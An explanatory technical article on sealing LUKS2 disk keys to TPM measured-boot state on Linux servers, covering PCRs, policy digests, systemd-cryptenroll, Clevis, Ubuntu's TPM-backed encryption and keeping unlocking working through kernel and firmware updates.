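# Sealing Disk and Model-Storage Keys to Measured Boot State

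## How servers encrypt disks and record how they booted

Full-disk encryption scrambles everything on a storage drive, so a computer can read the drive only after it receives the key. The standard format on Linux is LUKS2 (Linux Unified Key Setup, version 2). People use it on servers that hold customer records, backups or model checkpoints (saved copies of an AI model's weights, often with the state of the training run).

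A server usually restarts with nobody there to type a passphrase, for example after a power cut or an automatic update, so it has to unlock its disk automatically. According to *Setting up LUKS disk encryption*, a guide for Flatcar, a Linux distribution for container servers, this is hard to do securely against an attacker with prolonged physical access. An easy method is to store a key file on an unencrypted part of the same drive, but then anyone who steals the drive also gets the key.

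So the key, or something needed to produce it, must be kept somewhere else, and some component must check the conditions before releasing it. Many of these checks rely on a record of how the machine started.

### One volume key, several keyslots

LUKS2 encrypts the data with a random volume key and keeps encrypted copies of that key at the front of the disk, each in its own keyslot. Because a passphrase protects only a copy of the key, the owner can change the passphrase in seconds without rewriting terabytes of data.

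The *LUKS2 On-Disk Format Specification* (Brož, 2022) divides the front of the disk into three areas. The first is a 4,096-byte binary header that identifies the disk and contains a checksum. The second is JSON text that lists the keyslots, the ciphers and the position of the encrypted data. The disk stores two copies of both areas so that one damaged sector there does not lock the owner out. The third area holds the keyslots, which are stored only once.

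To open a slot, the software combines the passphrase with a random value from the header (a salt) and runs both through a deliberately slow function, usually Argon2 or PBKDF2, so that trying many passphrases takes a long time. It uses the result to decrypt the slot, which yields a candidate volume key. The software then computes a digest of the candidate and compares it with the one in the header. It opens the disk if the digests match and otherwise rejects the passphrase.

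The slots for a disk's data normally all contain the same key, so any one of them can unlock all the data, and the disk is only as secure as its weakest slot. The reference implementation allows up to 32 slots. If an administrator adds a well-protected automatic slot but forgets about a slot with a weak passphrase set during installation, unlocking becomes more convenient but the disk is no more secure.

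Different slots can be unlocked by different kinds of secret. The manual page of systemd-cryptenroll, an enrolment tool from systemd (the suite that starts and manages most Linux systems), lists ordinary passphrases, smartcards, FIDO2 security tokens, TPM chips and recovery keys. A recovery key is a long passphrase that the computer generates at random, and it opens the disk however the machine booted. LUKS2 also has records called tokens, which specify where the software can obtain the passphrase for a particular slot. An unattended server can use such a record to get the passphrase from a chip on its own mainboard or from a machine across the network, and the disk encryption is the same either way.

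Erasing a slot does not change the volume key. Brož points out that someone who kept a copy of the volume key can still activate the disk after its slots are gone. Someone with an old backup of the header and an old passphrase can do the same, because the backup includes the old slots. Only re-encrypting the data under a new volume key prevents both.

Anyone who has the disk can also read the header, and its checksum detects only accidental changes. An attacker can alter the header or replace it, which will matter when checking whether the right system is requesting the key.

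### How a TPM records a boot

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip on the mainboard, or on some machines a component of the firmware, that holds keys and releases secrets only under set conditions, such as the machine having booted in a particular way. For this condition, the TPM uses Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each of which holds one hash. A typical TPM has 24 PCRs, according to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists the Linux components that write to each register.

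Software cannot write a value of its own choosing into PCR. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry specification for these chips, permits only two kinds of change: a reset and an operation called extend. With the SHA-256 hash function, extend works like this:

```
PCR_new = SHA-256(PCR_old || digest)
```

The double bar joins two values end to end, and the digest is the hash of whatever the software is recording. SHA-256 turns any input into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output.

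Suppose a register starts as 32 zero bytes and the boot loader records two files in it, first the kernel and then the initrd. The initrd is the small temporary system that Linux loads into memory with the kernel. On an encrypted server, it fetches the key and unlocks the root disk.

```
P0 = 00 00 ... 00
P1 = SHA-256(P0 || SHA-256(kernel))
P2 = SHA-256(P1 || SHA-256(initrd))
```

Now suppose an intruder replaces the initrd with a version that also saves a copy of the disk key. The kernel is unchanged, so P1 is the same. Changing even one byte of the initrd changes its hash, so the register ends at a different value, P2′. The altered initrd has full access to the TPM once it runs, but its hash was extended into the register before it started, and it can only extend the register further. To get back to P2, it would need a digest d for which SHA-256(P2′ || d) equals P2. The best known way to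 find one is guessing, which would take about 2^256 tries.

The order of measurements also matters. Measuring the kernel before the initrd produces a different final value than measuring the initrd first, so that value represents the whole sequence of events.

This protection would fail if software could reset the register to zero and replay the digests of an honest boot. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) therefore allows PCRs 0 to 15 to be reset only when the machine itself resets, which sends the processor back to the first instructions of the firmware. Those instructions are the only part of the boot that no earlier code has measured, so the specification treats them as implicitly trusted and requires that only means under the manufacturer's control can change them. From there, each stage must hash the next one into a PCR before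 running it, a practice called measured boot.

The TPM receives only digests of the programs, so it cannot verify that a digest matches the code about to run.

A TPM may keep parallel sets of PCRs, called banks, for different hash functions such as SHA-1 and SHA-256. An extend operation changes only the banks for which it supplies a digest. The firmware profile requires the firmware to extend every active bank. If it skipped one, that bank would still hold its starting value when the operating system took over, and later software could extend it with the digests of a boot that never happened.

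A PCR holds only a hash, so nobody can tell from it what ran. The firmware and the operating system therefore also keep event logs, with an entry for each measurement. The logs are ordinary data that an intruder could edit, but anyone can repeat the extends from the logged digests and check whether the result matches the PCR.

### From power-on to the root disk

Seven of the registers matter most on an encrypted server. Their assignments come from the registry of the UAPI Group.

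| PCR | What it records | What changes its value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code | A firmware update |
| 4 | Boot loader and other programs that the firmware starts | A boot loader update; a new kernel, if it starts as a firmware program |
| 7 | Whether Secure Boot is on, and its certificates | Switching Secure Boot on or off; a certificate update |
| 9 | Files that the boot loader GRUB reads; initrds that the kernel receives | A new kernel or initrd |
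| 11 | All parts of a unified kernel image, then words that mark the boot phase | A new image; progress through the boot |
| 12 | Kernel command line from outside the image, credentials, add-ons | A change to any of these |
| 15 | A value derived from the disk's volume key; machine ID; file system identities | A different disk or installation |

At power-on, the processor runs the first part of the firmware, which measures the rest of the firmware code into PCR 0. The firmware records the state of Secure Boot, which checks program signatures, in PCR 7. It then hashes the boot loader into PCR 4 and starts the loader. At the handover, it extends a separator into its registers so the operating system cannot later reproduce a value from the firmware phase.

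Many servers boot through GRUB, which is loaded by a small signed program called shim. GRUB loads the kernel and the initrd as separate files. According to the source-code walkthrough in TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, GRUB measures its commands and the kernel command line into PCR 8 and the files it opens into PCR 9. This record is thorough, but the resulting PCR values are hard to predict. Flatcar boots through GRUB, and according to its guide, the values depend on the configuration code that GRUB executes. An administrator therefore has to read them from each machine, even when the servers run the same version.

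The alternative is a unified kernel image (UKI), a single signed file that holds the kernel, the initrd and the kernel command line. A short program at its front, systemd-stub, measures the name and then the content of each part into PCR 11. Those parts are fixed at build time, so the builder can calculate their contribution to PCR 11 before any server boots the file. PCR 4 should cover the same data, but the UAPI Group considers PCR 11 much easier to calculate in advance. If someone passes the kernel a different command line from outside the file, PCR 12 records it.

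According to its documentation, systemd extends PCR 11 with the word "enter-initrd" once the initrd is running and with "leave-initrd" when the initrd finishes. It adds further words as the system comes up. PCR 11 therefore takes a series of values during one boot, and programs that start later cannot unseal a secret tied to the value just after "enter-initrd", even on the same unmodified machine.

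Between those two words, the initrd obtains a secret for one of the keyslots and opens the root disk. Only then can systemd record anything about that disk in PCR 15. It records a keyed hash (an HMAC) computed from the volume key, the volume's name and its identifier, so that different disks leave different traces and the trace does not reveal the key. While the initrd is still asking for the root disk's key, PCR 15 normally holds its starting value, so it cannot be used to identify the disk about to be opened.

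A server that boots through GRUB may lack part of this record, because by default systemd makes its later measurements, including those in PCR 15, only on systems that booted through systemd-stub.

People often run Secure Boot and measured boot together and confuse them. With Secure Boot, the firmware refuses to start a boot program that has no accepted signature. Measured boot only records what ran. In the usual Linux boot chain of 2022, as *Brave New Trusted Boot World* described it, distributions generated the initrd on each machine and left it unsigned, so the signature checks covered shim, GRUB and the kernel but not the initrd, which fetches the disk key. Secure Boot therefore lets the altered initrd from the example run. Measured boot does too, but if the boot loader or the kernel hashes the initrd first, PCR 9 no longer has the expected value, and anything that depends on that value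 can refuse. In a UKI, the signature also covers the initrd. An old kernel with a known vulnerability may still have a valid signature, in which case it passes Secure Boot and leaves the same PCR 7 value as a newer kernel signed under the same certificate, but a different value in PCR 4 or PCR 11.

### Five cases and three views

How much any of this is worth depends on what happens to the server. Five cases cover most of what an owner has to fear:

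- Drive stolen. Someone removes the drive, or gets hold of a copy of its contents, and leaves the rest of the machine behind.
- Whole server stolen. The thief has the drive, the mainboard and the TPM together, and as much time as he likes.
- Server altered and put back. An intruder with a short spell of physical access changes boot files, the disk or the hardware, and the owner goes on using the machine.
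- Running server compromised. The attacker gets in after the disk has opened, when the volume key is in memory and the files are readable to any program with sufficient rights.
- Server retired. The owner sells, returns or scraps the machine or its drive, and whatever the keyslots still hold goes with it.

Theft of the drive alone is the easiest case to defend against. According to Flatcar, even a TPM that reveals its secret unconditionally stops a thief who takes the drive but leaves the mainboard. The other four cases are harder, and designers of these systems disagree about what should decide whether a restarting server gets its key.

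There are three views on what should control access to a server's key. The first is that the server's own TPM should control it, by releasing a sealed secret only when the PCRs satisfy a policy. The second is that access should depend on the network, so that the server can recompute its key only while it can reach a key server, such as Tang, on its home network, which a stolen machine plugged in elsewhere cannot reach. The third is that a separate verifier should control access. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) describes an arrangement in which the verifier receives the event log and PCR values as evidence and compares them with reference values before anyone releases a key.

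## Sealing the key in the server's own TPM

The simplest of these arrangements needs no second machine. The server's TPM seals (encrypts) a secret that opens one of the keyslots, then unseals (decrypts) it at a later boot that meets the owner's conditions.

Sealing the key in the server's own TPM lets the server restart with few other systems working. After a power cut, it can unlock its disk while the network switches are still starting. Nobody has to run, patch or back up a key server. No central store holds the whole fleet's keys, and anything an attacker extracts from one server's TPM is useless against other servers.

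Passphrases are also less random than the secrets a TPM can protect. ArchWiki's *Clevis*, a guide to the unlocking tool of that name, estimates that an average person can remember 20 to 30 bits of entropy, or about a million to a billion possibilities. Modern ciphers use keys of 128 or 256 bits. A TPM can protect a secret as random as the cipher key, and nobody has to type it.

The TPM checks the machine as well as the key, according to a progress report by Ubuntu's developers on version 25.10 of their Linux distribution. It unlocks the disk only if the hardware and early boot software are still the ones the owner trusted at installation.

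Fedora Magazine's *Automatically decrypt your disk using TPM2* is more careful. It describes the TPM as an alternative factor and warns readers not to count it as a second one, because either the chip or the passphrase can unlock the disk. It rates the TPM as about as secure as a passphrase if the owner sets it up well and the manufacturer made no mistakes. That seems fair for a stolen drive, but not for a stolen server. As ArchWiki warns, a thief who takes the whole machine can switch it on, and if he changes nothing, the TPM unseals the secret as it does after any other restart. The data's security then depends on the login prompt and on how hard it is to read the key out of memory.

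### Enrolling the disk

To set up automatic unlocking, an administrator runs a tool once on the installed server. With systemd-cryptenroll, the process goes like this:

1. The administrator opens the disk with a secret that already works, because the tool needs the volume key to make another encrypted copy of it. systemd accepts a passphrase, a recovery key, a FIDO2 token or an existing TPM enrolment.
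2. The tool generates a new random secret.
3. It finds the TPM's storage root key, a key whose private half never leaves the chip. systemd looks for it at a fixed address inside the TPM (0x81000001) and creates it if it is missing.
4. It calculates a policy digest, a single hash that stands for all the conditions under which the TPM may release the secret.
5. The TPM encrypts the secret under the storage root key, together with the policy digest, and returns the result as a small block of data, the sealed blob.
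6. The tool adds a keyslot that the random secret opens and writes the blob into a token in the LUKS2 header.

After the last step, the secret exists only inside the blob. The TPM keeps the storage root key, while the sealed secret is on the disk, where anyone can copy it. Fedora Magazine writes that Clevis stores the secret in the TPM, a common but misleading description. A copy is useless without the chip, even to the owner after a mainboard failure, so a server that unlocks this way still needs a recovery key somewhere safe.

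One chip can serve any number of disks, since it stores nothing for each of them.

### The policy digest

A TPM builds a policy digest much as it builds a PCR value. The digest starts as zeros, and each policy command hashes something into it. The command for boot measurements is PolicyPCR, which Trusted Computing Group's TPM 2.0 specification defines as follows:

```
policy_new = H(policy_old || TPM_CC_PolicyPCR || pcrs || digestTPM)
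digestTPM  = H(values of the selected PCRs, joined in order)
```

H is a hash function, here SHA-256. TPM_CC_PolicyPCR is the command's number, 0000017F in hexadecimal, which keeps this condition from producing the same digest as another kind of condition. The term pcrs lists the chosen registers and their bank. Because the list goes into the hash, a policy on PCR 7 gives a different digest from a policy on PCR 4 even if the two registers hold the same value.

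Take a server that boots a unified kernel image, and suppose its owner wants to bind the secret to PCRs 7 and 11. Call the values that an honest boot leaves in them at the moment of unlocking P7 and P11. At enrolment the tool computes:

```
D = SHA-256(P7 || P11)
S = SHA-256(00...00 || 0000017F || [SHA-256 bank: 7, 11] || D)
```

The sealed blob contains S, and the TPM needs no other record of the expected values. If anyone changes S in the blob, the TPM detects the change when it loads the blob.

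**A boot that passes.** The server restarts after a power cut, and the initrd reads the token from the LUKS2 header. It loads the blob into the TPM and opens a policy session, a temporary record inside the chip whose digest starts at zero. Then it sends PolicyPCR with the list "7, 11". The TPM reads its own registers, finds the values P7 and P11, and updates the session's digest to S. When the initrd requests the secret, the TPM compares the session's digest with the one in the blob and returns the secret because they match. The initrd uses the secret to open the keyslot, gets the volume key and mounts the root disk.

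The boot fails if an intruder starts an older, vulnerable image that still has a valid signature. PCR 7 holds P7 as before, but PCR 11 now holds P11′.

```
D' = SHA-256(P7 || P11')
S' = SHA-256(00...00 || 0000017F || [SHA-256 bank: 7, 11] || D')
```

S′ differs from S, so the TPM returns an error. The old initrd can't bypass this check by supplying false register values, because PolicyPCR reads the values from the TPM itself. The disk stays locked until someone enters a passphrase or a recovery key.

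The TPM also refuses to release the key when the owner installs a new image and forgets to update the policy. It can't distinguish an attack from an update, and a failed comparison of two hashes doesn't show which register was wrong. An administrator has to look for the cause in the event logs.

A program might also try to pass the check early and keep the session for later. The specification prevents this with a counter that goes up when a PCR changes. The session records the count when PolicyPCR runs, and the TPM rejects the unseal request if the count has changed since then. So when systemd extends PCR 11 with "leave-initrd", any session that passed the check before then can no longer unseal the key.

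The TPM cannot protect the secret after releasing it. The secret then travels to the processor, on some machines over wires that a person can tap.

### What a successful unseal proves

The formula is the same for any registers the owner picks, but what the TPM has established when it releases the secret depends heavily on that choice.

If a key is sealed without any platform configuration registers (PCRs), the only requirement is that the same TPM unseals it. This protects the key from someone who has only the drive, but not from someone who starts the server from a USB stick, because the system on the stick can read the sealed blob from the drive's header and use the same TPM to unseal it.

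With PCR 7, the secret stays sealed if an intruder turns Secure Boot off to run his own program. But the register doesn't identify which program ran. Fedora Magazine lists the registers that change when someone boots a Fedora live image as 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10. PCR 7 isn't among them because the live image carries signatures that the firmware already accepts. Binding to PCR 7 alone therefore gives little protection, since an intruder can unseal the secret from a signed live system on a USB stick. On a server that boots through GRUB, he can do it without the stick by altering the initrd or kernel command line, which also leaves PCR 7 unchanged.

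Adding PCR 11 closes most of this gap on a server with a unified kernel image. The TPM then releases the secret only to one exact image, and only during the right boot phase.

| Registers | What a successful unseal proves | What would also pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | The request came through the same TPM | Any system that someone starts on that server |
| 7 | Same TPM; Secure Boot in the same state, with the same certificates | A signed live system; with GRUB, an altered initrd or command line |
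| 7 and 11, with a unified kernel image | Same TPM and Secure Boot state; this exact image, in the expected boot phase | The same image with outside settings that only PCR 12 records, or with a substituted disk |

If the administrator enrols the disk on a server that has finished booting and gives systemd-cryptenroll only the register numbers 7 and 11, the next unattended restart will fail. The tool reads the registers' current values, and by then PCR 11 includes the words for later boot phases, so its value is one that the initrd will never see. The administrator can instead calculate the expected hash from the image and write it after the register number. More often, he would use a signed PCR policy, which accepts any values that a named key has signed and covers PCR 11 by default.

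The other mistake is to bind the key to PCR 11 on a server that doesn't use systemd-stub. Nothing measures an image into that register there, so it normally keeps its starting value. A different system booted through GRUB has the same value in PCR 11, so the binding adds almost no protection.

For a GRUB server, Fedora Magazine instead binds the disk to PCRs 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The administrator then has to bind the disk again after every kernel update, because each update builds a new initrd, which changes PCR 9. Fedora Magazine suggests leaving out PCR 9 if live images are the only worry, but says this gives up protection against an altered initrd. That seems a poor choice for an unattended server, since the initrd handles the key.

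According to Fedora Magazine, the value of PCR 1 changes if someone plugs in a USB stick with a live system before the boot, even if the server then starts from its own disk. If the key is sealed to PCR 1 and a technician leaves such a stick in the machine, the next automatic restart will stop at a passphrase prompt.

systemd recommends some combination of PCRs 7, 11 and 14. PCR 14 matters on servers that boot through shim, which records there the extra certificates that an owner has added for his own programs. systemd advises against PCRs 0 and 2, which cover the mainboard's firmware and the firmware of plug-in cards. They change with every firmware update, and the reasoning is that the certificates in PCR 7 already vouch for the same code.

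That reasoning is stronger for plug-in cards than for the mainboard. With Secure Boot on, the mainboard firmware checks the signature of a card's code before running it. But the same firmware also writes PCR 7, so binding a secret to PCRs 7 and 11 relies on that firmware being trustworthy. Binding the secret to PCR 0 as well would detect a change to the firmware, as long as the first instructions, which do the measuring, are intact. How useful this is depends on how often the owner updates the firmware and whether he can reach the server when he does.

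### Two tools for the same job

systemd-cryptenroll comes with systemd. Clevis is a separate program that gets keys through plug-ins, which it calls pins, and its TPM pin does much the same work. The ArchWiki guide prints a sample of what the pin produces, and decoding the text shows how the two differ in what they store. systemd seals the secret for the keyslot. The Clevis sample contains a sealed encryption key and, next to it, the protected data, which Clevis has encrypted with that key using AES-256. When Clevis binds a disk, the protected data is the passphrase for a new keyslot. Clevis asks the TPM for the encryption key, decrypts the passphrase and opens the slot with it. The extra layer makes no difference to security here, but it lets Clevis treat a TPM and a network server in the same way and even require both.

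| | systemd-cryptenroll | Clevis TPM pin |
|---|---|---|
| What the TPM seals | The secret for the keyslot | A key that decrypts the secret for the keyslot |
| Where the sealed data lies | Token in the LUKS2 header | Token in the LUKS2 header |
| PCRs bound by default | None | None |
| Enrolment without the chip | Yes, with the TPM's public key | ArchWiki describes none |
| PIN | Optional | ArchWiki describes none |

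With no further options, either tool applies the weakest policy. ArchWiki's sample sealed object, made by a command with an empty configuration, has a zero-length policy digest, so the TPM that made it will release the key to any software that requests it. systemd bound keys to PCR 7 by default until 2025 and now binds them to no registers. However, if the server has a public key for signed policies, or a pcrlock policy (a list of acceptable values predicted on the machine itself), in one of the standard directories, the tool uses it automatically. The same command can therefore bind the key to the TPM alone on one server and add a strict policy on another, so the token is worth checking afterwards to see which policy was applied.

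Clevis also lets the administrator choose the PCR bank. According to ArchWiki, as of August 2022 it supported only SHA-1 and SHA-256 and used SHA-1 by default. If the SHA-1 bank is disabled, binding to PCRs fails with an error until the administrator specifies SHA-256. If both banks are enabled, SHA-256 is still the better choice because researchers have found practical collisions in SHA-1.

Both tools normally seal the secret to the register values at the time of enrollment. An administrator who has just installed a new initrd should therefore restart before enrolling the disk. Otherwise the tool will seal the secret to the old initrd, which the server will not load at the next boot.

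#### Enrolling for a chip in another machine

Sealing for a TPM requires only the public half of its storage root key, so systemd-cryptenroll can do the whole calculation on a different computer. systemd writes this public key to a file during boot, and an administrator can also request it with a command. The administrator copies the file to the machine where disks are prepared and passes it to the tool. To bind the sealed key to PCRs, the administrator must also supply their expected values, because the tool can't read them from the server's TPM on that machine.

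This suits a workshop that installs many servers from one image, but security then depends partly on the file. If someone replaces it with the public key of another TPM, the tool will seal the secret for that TPM and report success. The administrator would probably notice only when the server failed to unlock its disk. By then, the other TPM's owner could unlock the disk if he had a copy of it.

#### Adding a PIN

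systemd-cryptenroll can make the TPM demand a PIN in addition to the right PCR values. The name is historical, and any characters will do. A short PIN is enough because the TPM counts wrong attempts and, beyond a limit, refuses further ones for a while, so nobody can run through all the combinations. A thief with the whole server then has the chip and the honest boot state but still lacks the PIN.

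The TPM has a single lockout counter, so wrong guesses for one disk can block every other secret that the counter protects. systemd leaves the TPM's limit on wrong guesses and its waiting time unchanged, but an administrator can inspect them with tpm2_getcap and change them with tpm2_dictionarylockout.

A PIN is of little use on an unattended server, because someone has to enter it at each boot. It makes sense for a machine that restarts rarely and has a remote console.

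### Ubuntu's built-in encryption and GPU servers

Both tools leave the administrator to choose the registers and make repairs after an update. Ubuntu has been building a version that does both automatically. Its installer offers TPM-backed disk encryption only after checking that Secure Boot is on and that the TPM is recent enough and has no known unpatched vulnerabilities. The installer also generates a recovery key and makes the user save it before the first restart.

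Ubuntu ships the kernel for these installations as a snap, its own sealed package format, to control what the TPM measures. This caused a problem for machines with NVIDIA graphics processors, because NVIDIA's driver includes a kernel module that is not part of the Linux kernel. Administrators commonly install such modules with DKMS, which compiles them on the machine for whichever kernel it runs, but a kernel inside a snap does not allow this. As late as 2025, Ubuntu's TPM encryption supported no external kernel modules, and the advice for anyone who needed both such modules and TPM encryption was to use Clevis until Ubuntu 26.04. Ubuntu's progress report on 25.10 described NVIDIA support as unfinished work that relied on snap components, which are optional parts of a snap.

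Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, announced in *What’s new in security for Ubuntu 26.04 LTS?* that TPM-backed encryption was no longer experimental and was ready for production. According to the release notes for 26.04, NVIDIA's drivers now work with this encryption, and they are the only external kernel drivers that do. An owner still cannot add others through DKMS.

The 2025 obstacle should therefore be gone, but at least one user found it only partly removed. In the forum thread *Any documentation on using Nvidia with TPM FDE?*, he reports that the kernel module from the snap loaded correctly on 26.04, but that after he installed NVIDIA's other software from Ubuntu's ordinary packages, the diagnostic program nvidia-smi found no GPU. He says he gave up after weeks of trying. He also complains that the kernel snap and the ordinary packages do not receive updates at the same pace. That might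 be the cause, since NVIDIA's libraries and its kernel module have to match in version, but nobody in the thread established it. This is one person's experience, apparently with a laptop, but it is a warning for anyone with a GPU server, because the server can't run a model on its GPUs without those libraries.

Other limits in the release notes matter to servers too:

- The kernel snap lacks some modules, among them vmd, which certain RAID configurations of NVMe drives require. The owner may have to switch RAID off in the firmware, and if he can't, the drives are unavailable.
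- Ubuntu does not support re-encrypting the disk. An owner who suspects that someone has copied the volume key can't replace it in place and has to move the data to a newly encrypted disk.
- If a user forgets the PIN or passphrase and starts the machine with the recovery key, he can no longer remove or replace the forgotten one, and has to use the recovery key at every later boot.

Ubuntu 26.10 followed on 15 October, according to Canonical (2026). A French article on its beta, *La version bêta de Linux Ubuntu 26.10 propose des mises à jour*, reports that Ubuntu had extended TPM encryption to machines without a hardware root of trust, meaning hardware that protects or checks the first firmware instructions before they run. More machines can now use the feature, but PCR values on the added machines are less trustworthy, because an intruder who can rewrite the code that makes the first measurement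 can make it report the old firmware's hash.

Owners of GPU servers that need no external driver except NVIDIA's can now try the built-in system, but they should test that the GPUs work before putting anything on the disk. Servers that also need a storage or network driver through DKMS still need an ordinary Ubuntu installation with Clevis or systemd-cryptenroll, where administrators have to choose the registers themselves.

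## Keeping the key available through firmware and kernel updates

A literal PCR policy, which lists exact register values, stops working when an update changes one of those values. If the policy includes PCR 11, a healthy server that installs a new kernel image overnight and restarts will wait at a passphrase prompt until an administrator responds.

The administrator can seal the key again before the restart. Because the new measured values appear only once the new image has booted, this means either calculating them in advance, which is hard with GRUB, or dropping the condition for one boot. Other programs on the server may also have sealed secrets, and each secret would need a new seal before the update and its old seal removed afterwards. According to *Brave New Trusted Boot World*, general-purpose Linux systems had no mechanism for this in 2022.

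### Why systemd 258 dropped PCR 7

Sealing the key to PCR 7 used to seem to solve this problem, because a new kernel from the same vendor doesn't change its value. By default, systemd-cryptenroll bound new disks to PCR 7.

Version 258 ended that default in 2025. According to systemd's release notes, Secure Boot policies now change at least as often as firmware code, because fwupd, a common Linux tool for firmware updates, usually delivers them too. A typical policy update adds an old, vulnerable boot loader to the list of programs that the firmware must refuse. This list is among the things PCR 7 records, so a security fix can lock the server. Firmware upgrades can do the same. A laptop owner reports on ArchWiki's *Talk:Systemd cryptenroll* that one invalidated his PCR 7 binding.

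The change affects only new enrolments. A disk that an older version bound to PCR 7 stays bound to it until someone enrols the disk again. For new disks, systemd recommends two replacements, a pcrlock policy for PCR 7 and a signed policy for PCR 11. The sealed blob can stay the same through an update under either policy, but the two differ in who approves the new values.

### Signed policies: the image's builder approves

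systemd 252 introduced signed PCR policies in 2022. If a distribution prepares its unified kernel images (UKIs) this way, then by default, as LWN's *Systemd 252 released* describes, disks bound to the TPM open only under kernels signed with the same key pair. The builder does four things for each image:

1. He gives the kernel, initrd, command line and other parts to a program called systemd-measure. It starts from a PCR 11 of all zeros and repeats the extends that systemd-stub will perform at boot, which yields the value the register will hold.
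2. The program calculates the policy digest for that value and signs it with the builder's private key. It does this for each hash bank, because the builder can't know which banks a given server's TPM has.
3. He puts the signatures into a section of the UKI named .pcrsig and the public key into one named .pcrpkey.
4. He signs the finished file for Secure Boot, usually with a different key.

Another systemd tool, ukify, can do all of this in one run. The stub measures every section except .pcrsig, because otherwise the builder would have to sign a value that depended on the signature itself.

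At enrolment, systemd-cryptenroll seals the secret to a policy that names the public key, here called K. The policy does not depend on the value of PCR 11 at that time, so an administrator can safely enrol the disk on a fully booted server.

At the next boot the stub hands the signature and the public key to the initrd. The initrd opens a policy session and runs PolicyPCR, which produces a digest *a* from the real register. The TPM then checks K's signature on *a*, and the initrd runs a second command, PolicyAuthorize. The TPM accepts it only if the signature is valid and the session's digest is exactly the signed one. It then discards *a* and puts a different digest, S, in its place:

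```
a = H(00...00 || TPM_CC_PolicyPCR || [SHA-256 bank: 11] || H(P11))
S = H(H(00...00 || TPM_CC_PolicyAuthorize || name of K))
```

As before, P11 is the value in PCR 11 and H is SHA-256. The outer hash can include an optional label, which is empty here. The name of K is a hash that identifies the key.

P11 appears in the first line but not the second. The sealed blob contains only S, so the builder can release more images, each with its own P11 and signature, without changing the blob. An image signed with another key leads to a different S. If someone copies a genuine signature into an altered image, PolicyPCR produces a digest that doesn't match the signed one, and PolicyAuthorize fails.

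#### Closing access after the initrd

The builder also decides how long the key remains available. During boot, systemd adds words such as "leave-initrd" to PCR 11 to mark the points where control passes from more privileged to less privileged code. If the builder has signed only the value that follows "enter-initrd", an intruder who later breaks into a network service can send the TPM the same blob and signature, but PolicyPCR no longer produces the signed digest, so the TPM does not release the key.

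Unless the builder limits the boot phases with the `--phase` option, systemd-measure signs PCR values for the running system as well as for the initrd, so the TPM will still unseal the key after the initrd has exited.

### pcrlock policies: the server approves

A signed policy suits a vendor who builds one image for many machines. It can't easily cover PCRs 0 to 7, which depend on each server's firmware and settings. systemd-pcrlock, added in version 255, predicts the values on the server itself.

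It works from component files. Each file describes one part of the boot, such as the firmware, the boot loader or a UKI, and lists the hashes expected from it. A component can have variants, such as two acceptable kernels. According to systemd's manual, the tool first reads the event logs of the current boot and checks them against the registers. It then tries to match every log entry to a component. For each register whose entries all match, it calculates every value the accepted variants could produce.

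If a register's log contains an entry that matches no component, pcrlock leaves that register out of the policy, even if the administrator requested it by number. This prevents a policy that no future boot could satisfy, but the policy may then cover fewer registers than requested. The tool's "predict" command is a useful check because it shows which registers are included.

To accept several values, pcrlock uses a TPM command called PolicyOR. Let *a* and *b* be the PolicyPCR digests for images A and B:

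```
N = H(00...00 || TPM_CC_PolicyOR || a || b)
S = H(00...00 || TPM_CC_PolicyAuthorizeNV || name of the NV index)
```

pcrlock writes N into an NV index, a small named area of the TPM's permanent storage. Suppose the server boots image B. PolicyPCR produces *b*. PolicyOR finds *b* in the list and replaces it with N. A third command, PolicyAuthorizeNV, compares N with the digest in the NV index and, if they match, replaces it with S, which is the digest in the sealed blob.

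The name of an NV index is a hash of its description, which includes the access rules but not the contents. pcrlock can therefore store a new N without changing S. If an intruder deletes the index and creates another with laxer write rules, the name changes and the disk stays locked. Lennart Poettering, systemd's founder and a principal developer of its TPM support, pointed to this property in *Discussion about using NV indexes for kernel properties like localities and PCRs* (2023).

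#### What stops someone from rewriting the stored policy

The arrangement depends on who can write to the index, a question Obenour (2023) raised on systemd's mailing list in *systemd-pcrlock*. According to the manual, writing requires a PIN, which pcrlock normally generates and stores encrypted in its policy file. The TPM decrypts the PIN only if the current boot satisfies the policy already in the index, so only a system that the old policy accepts can write the new one.

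A plain PIN has a weakness here, because a TPM doesn't include an index's password in its name. Someone with the right to delete the index could recreate it with their own password and the same name. In April 2024, openSUSE's developers noted an upcoming change that would protect the index with a signature instead. The name does include a rule requiring a signature from a particular key, which prevents this substitution.

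The default policy covers the period from the initrd through normal operation, presumably because pcrlock has to satisfy it to write updates on a running server. A disk enrolled this way doesn't get the protection of the boot phases. An administrator can narrow the period with the `--location` option, but then it seems the running system could no longer decrypt the PIN and the administrator would have to enter one manually at every update.

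The initrd needs the policy file to open the root disk, but the main copy is on that disk. Since version 256, pcrlock has put another copy on the unencrypted boot partition. An intruder who edits that copy can cause a lockout but can't unlock the disk, because the TPM still compares the result with the digest in its own storage.

Older TPMs can't do any of this. systemd requires a chip that follows version 1.38 or later of the TPM 2.0 specification. In the 2023 exchange with Poettering, the kernel developer James Bottomley wrote that most of the TPMs in his own machines followed an earlier revision that lacks PolicyAuthorizeNV. Poettering answered that systemd could act as if such chips didn't exist.

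### One kernel update under both methods

For example, a server running image A may be about to move to image B, with its disk key bound to PCR 11 by either method.

| Stage | Signed policy | pcrlock policy |
|---|---|---|
| Building B | The builder predicts digest *b* and signs it | Nothing extra |
| Installing B | The server copies one file to the boot partition | The server copies the file, adds B as a variant and writes N, which covers *a* and *b*, to the NV index |
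| Restarting into B | The signature on *b* passes; the session reaches S | *b* is in the list and N matches the index; the session reaches S |
| B turns out to be faulty | A still unlocks the disk | A still unlocks the disk |
| B works | Nothing to do; A keeps its access | The server removes A's variant and stores *b* alone; A loses its access |
| Someone forgot a step | An unsigned B can't unlock the disk | B can't unlock the disk or rewrite the policy; the administrator boots A and tries again |

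For the owner of one server, the signed policy is less work because an update only requires copying a file, and the TPM's contents don't change. With pcrlock, the update process also has to change the policy in the TPM before the restart. If the package manager crashes after installing the update but before changing the TPM policy, the server won't restart unattended.

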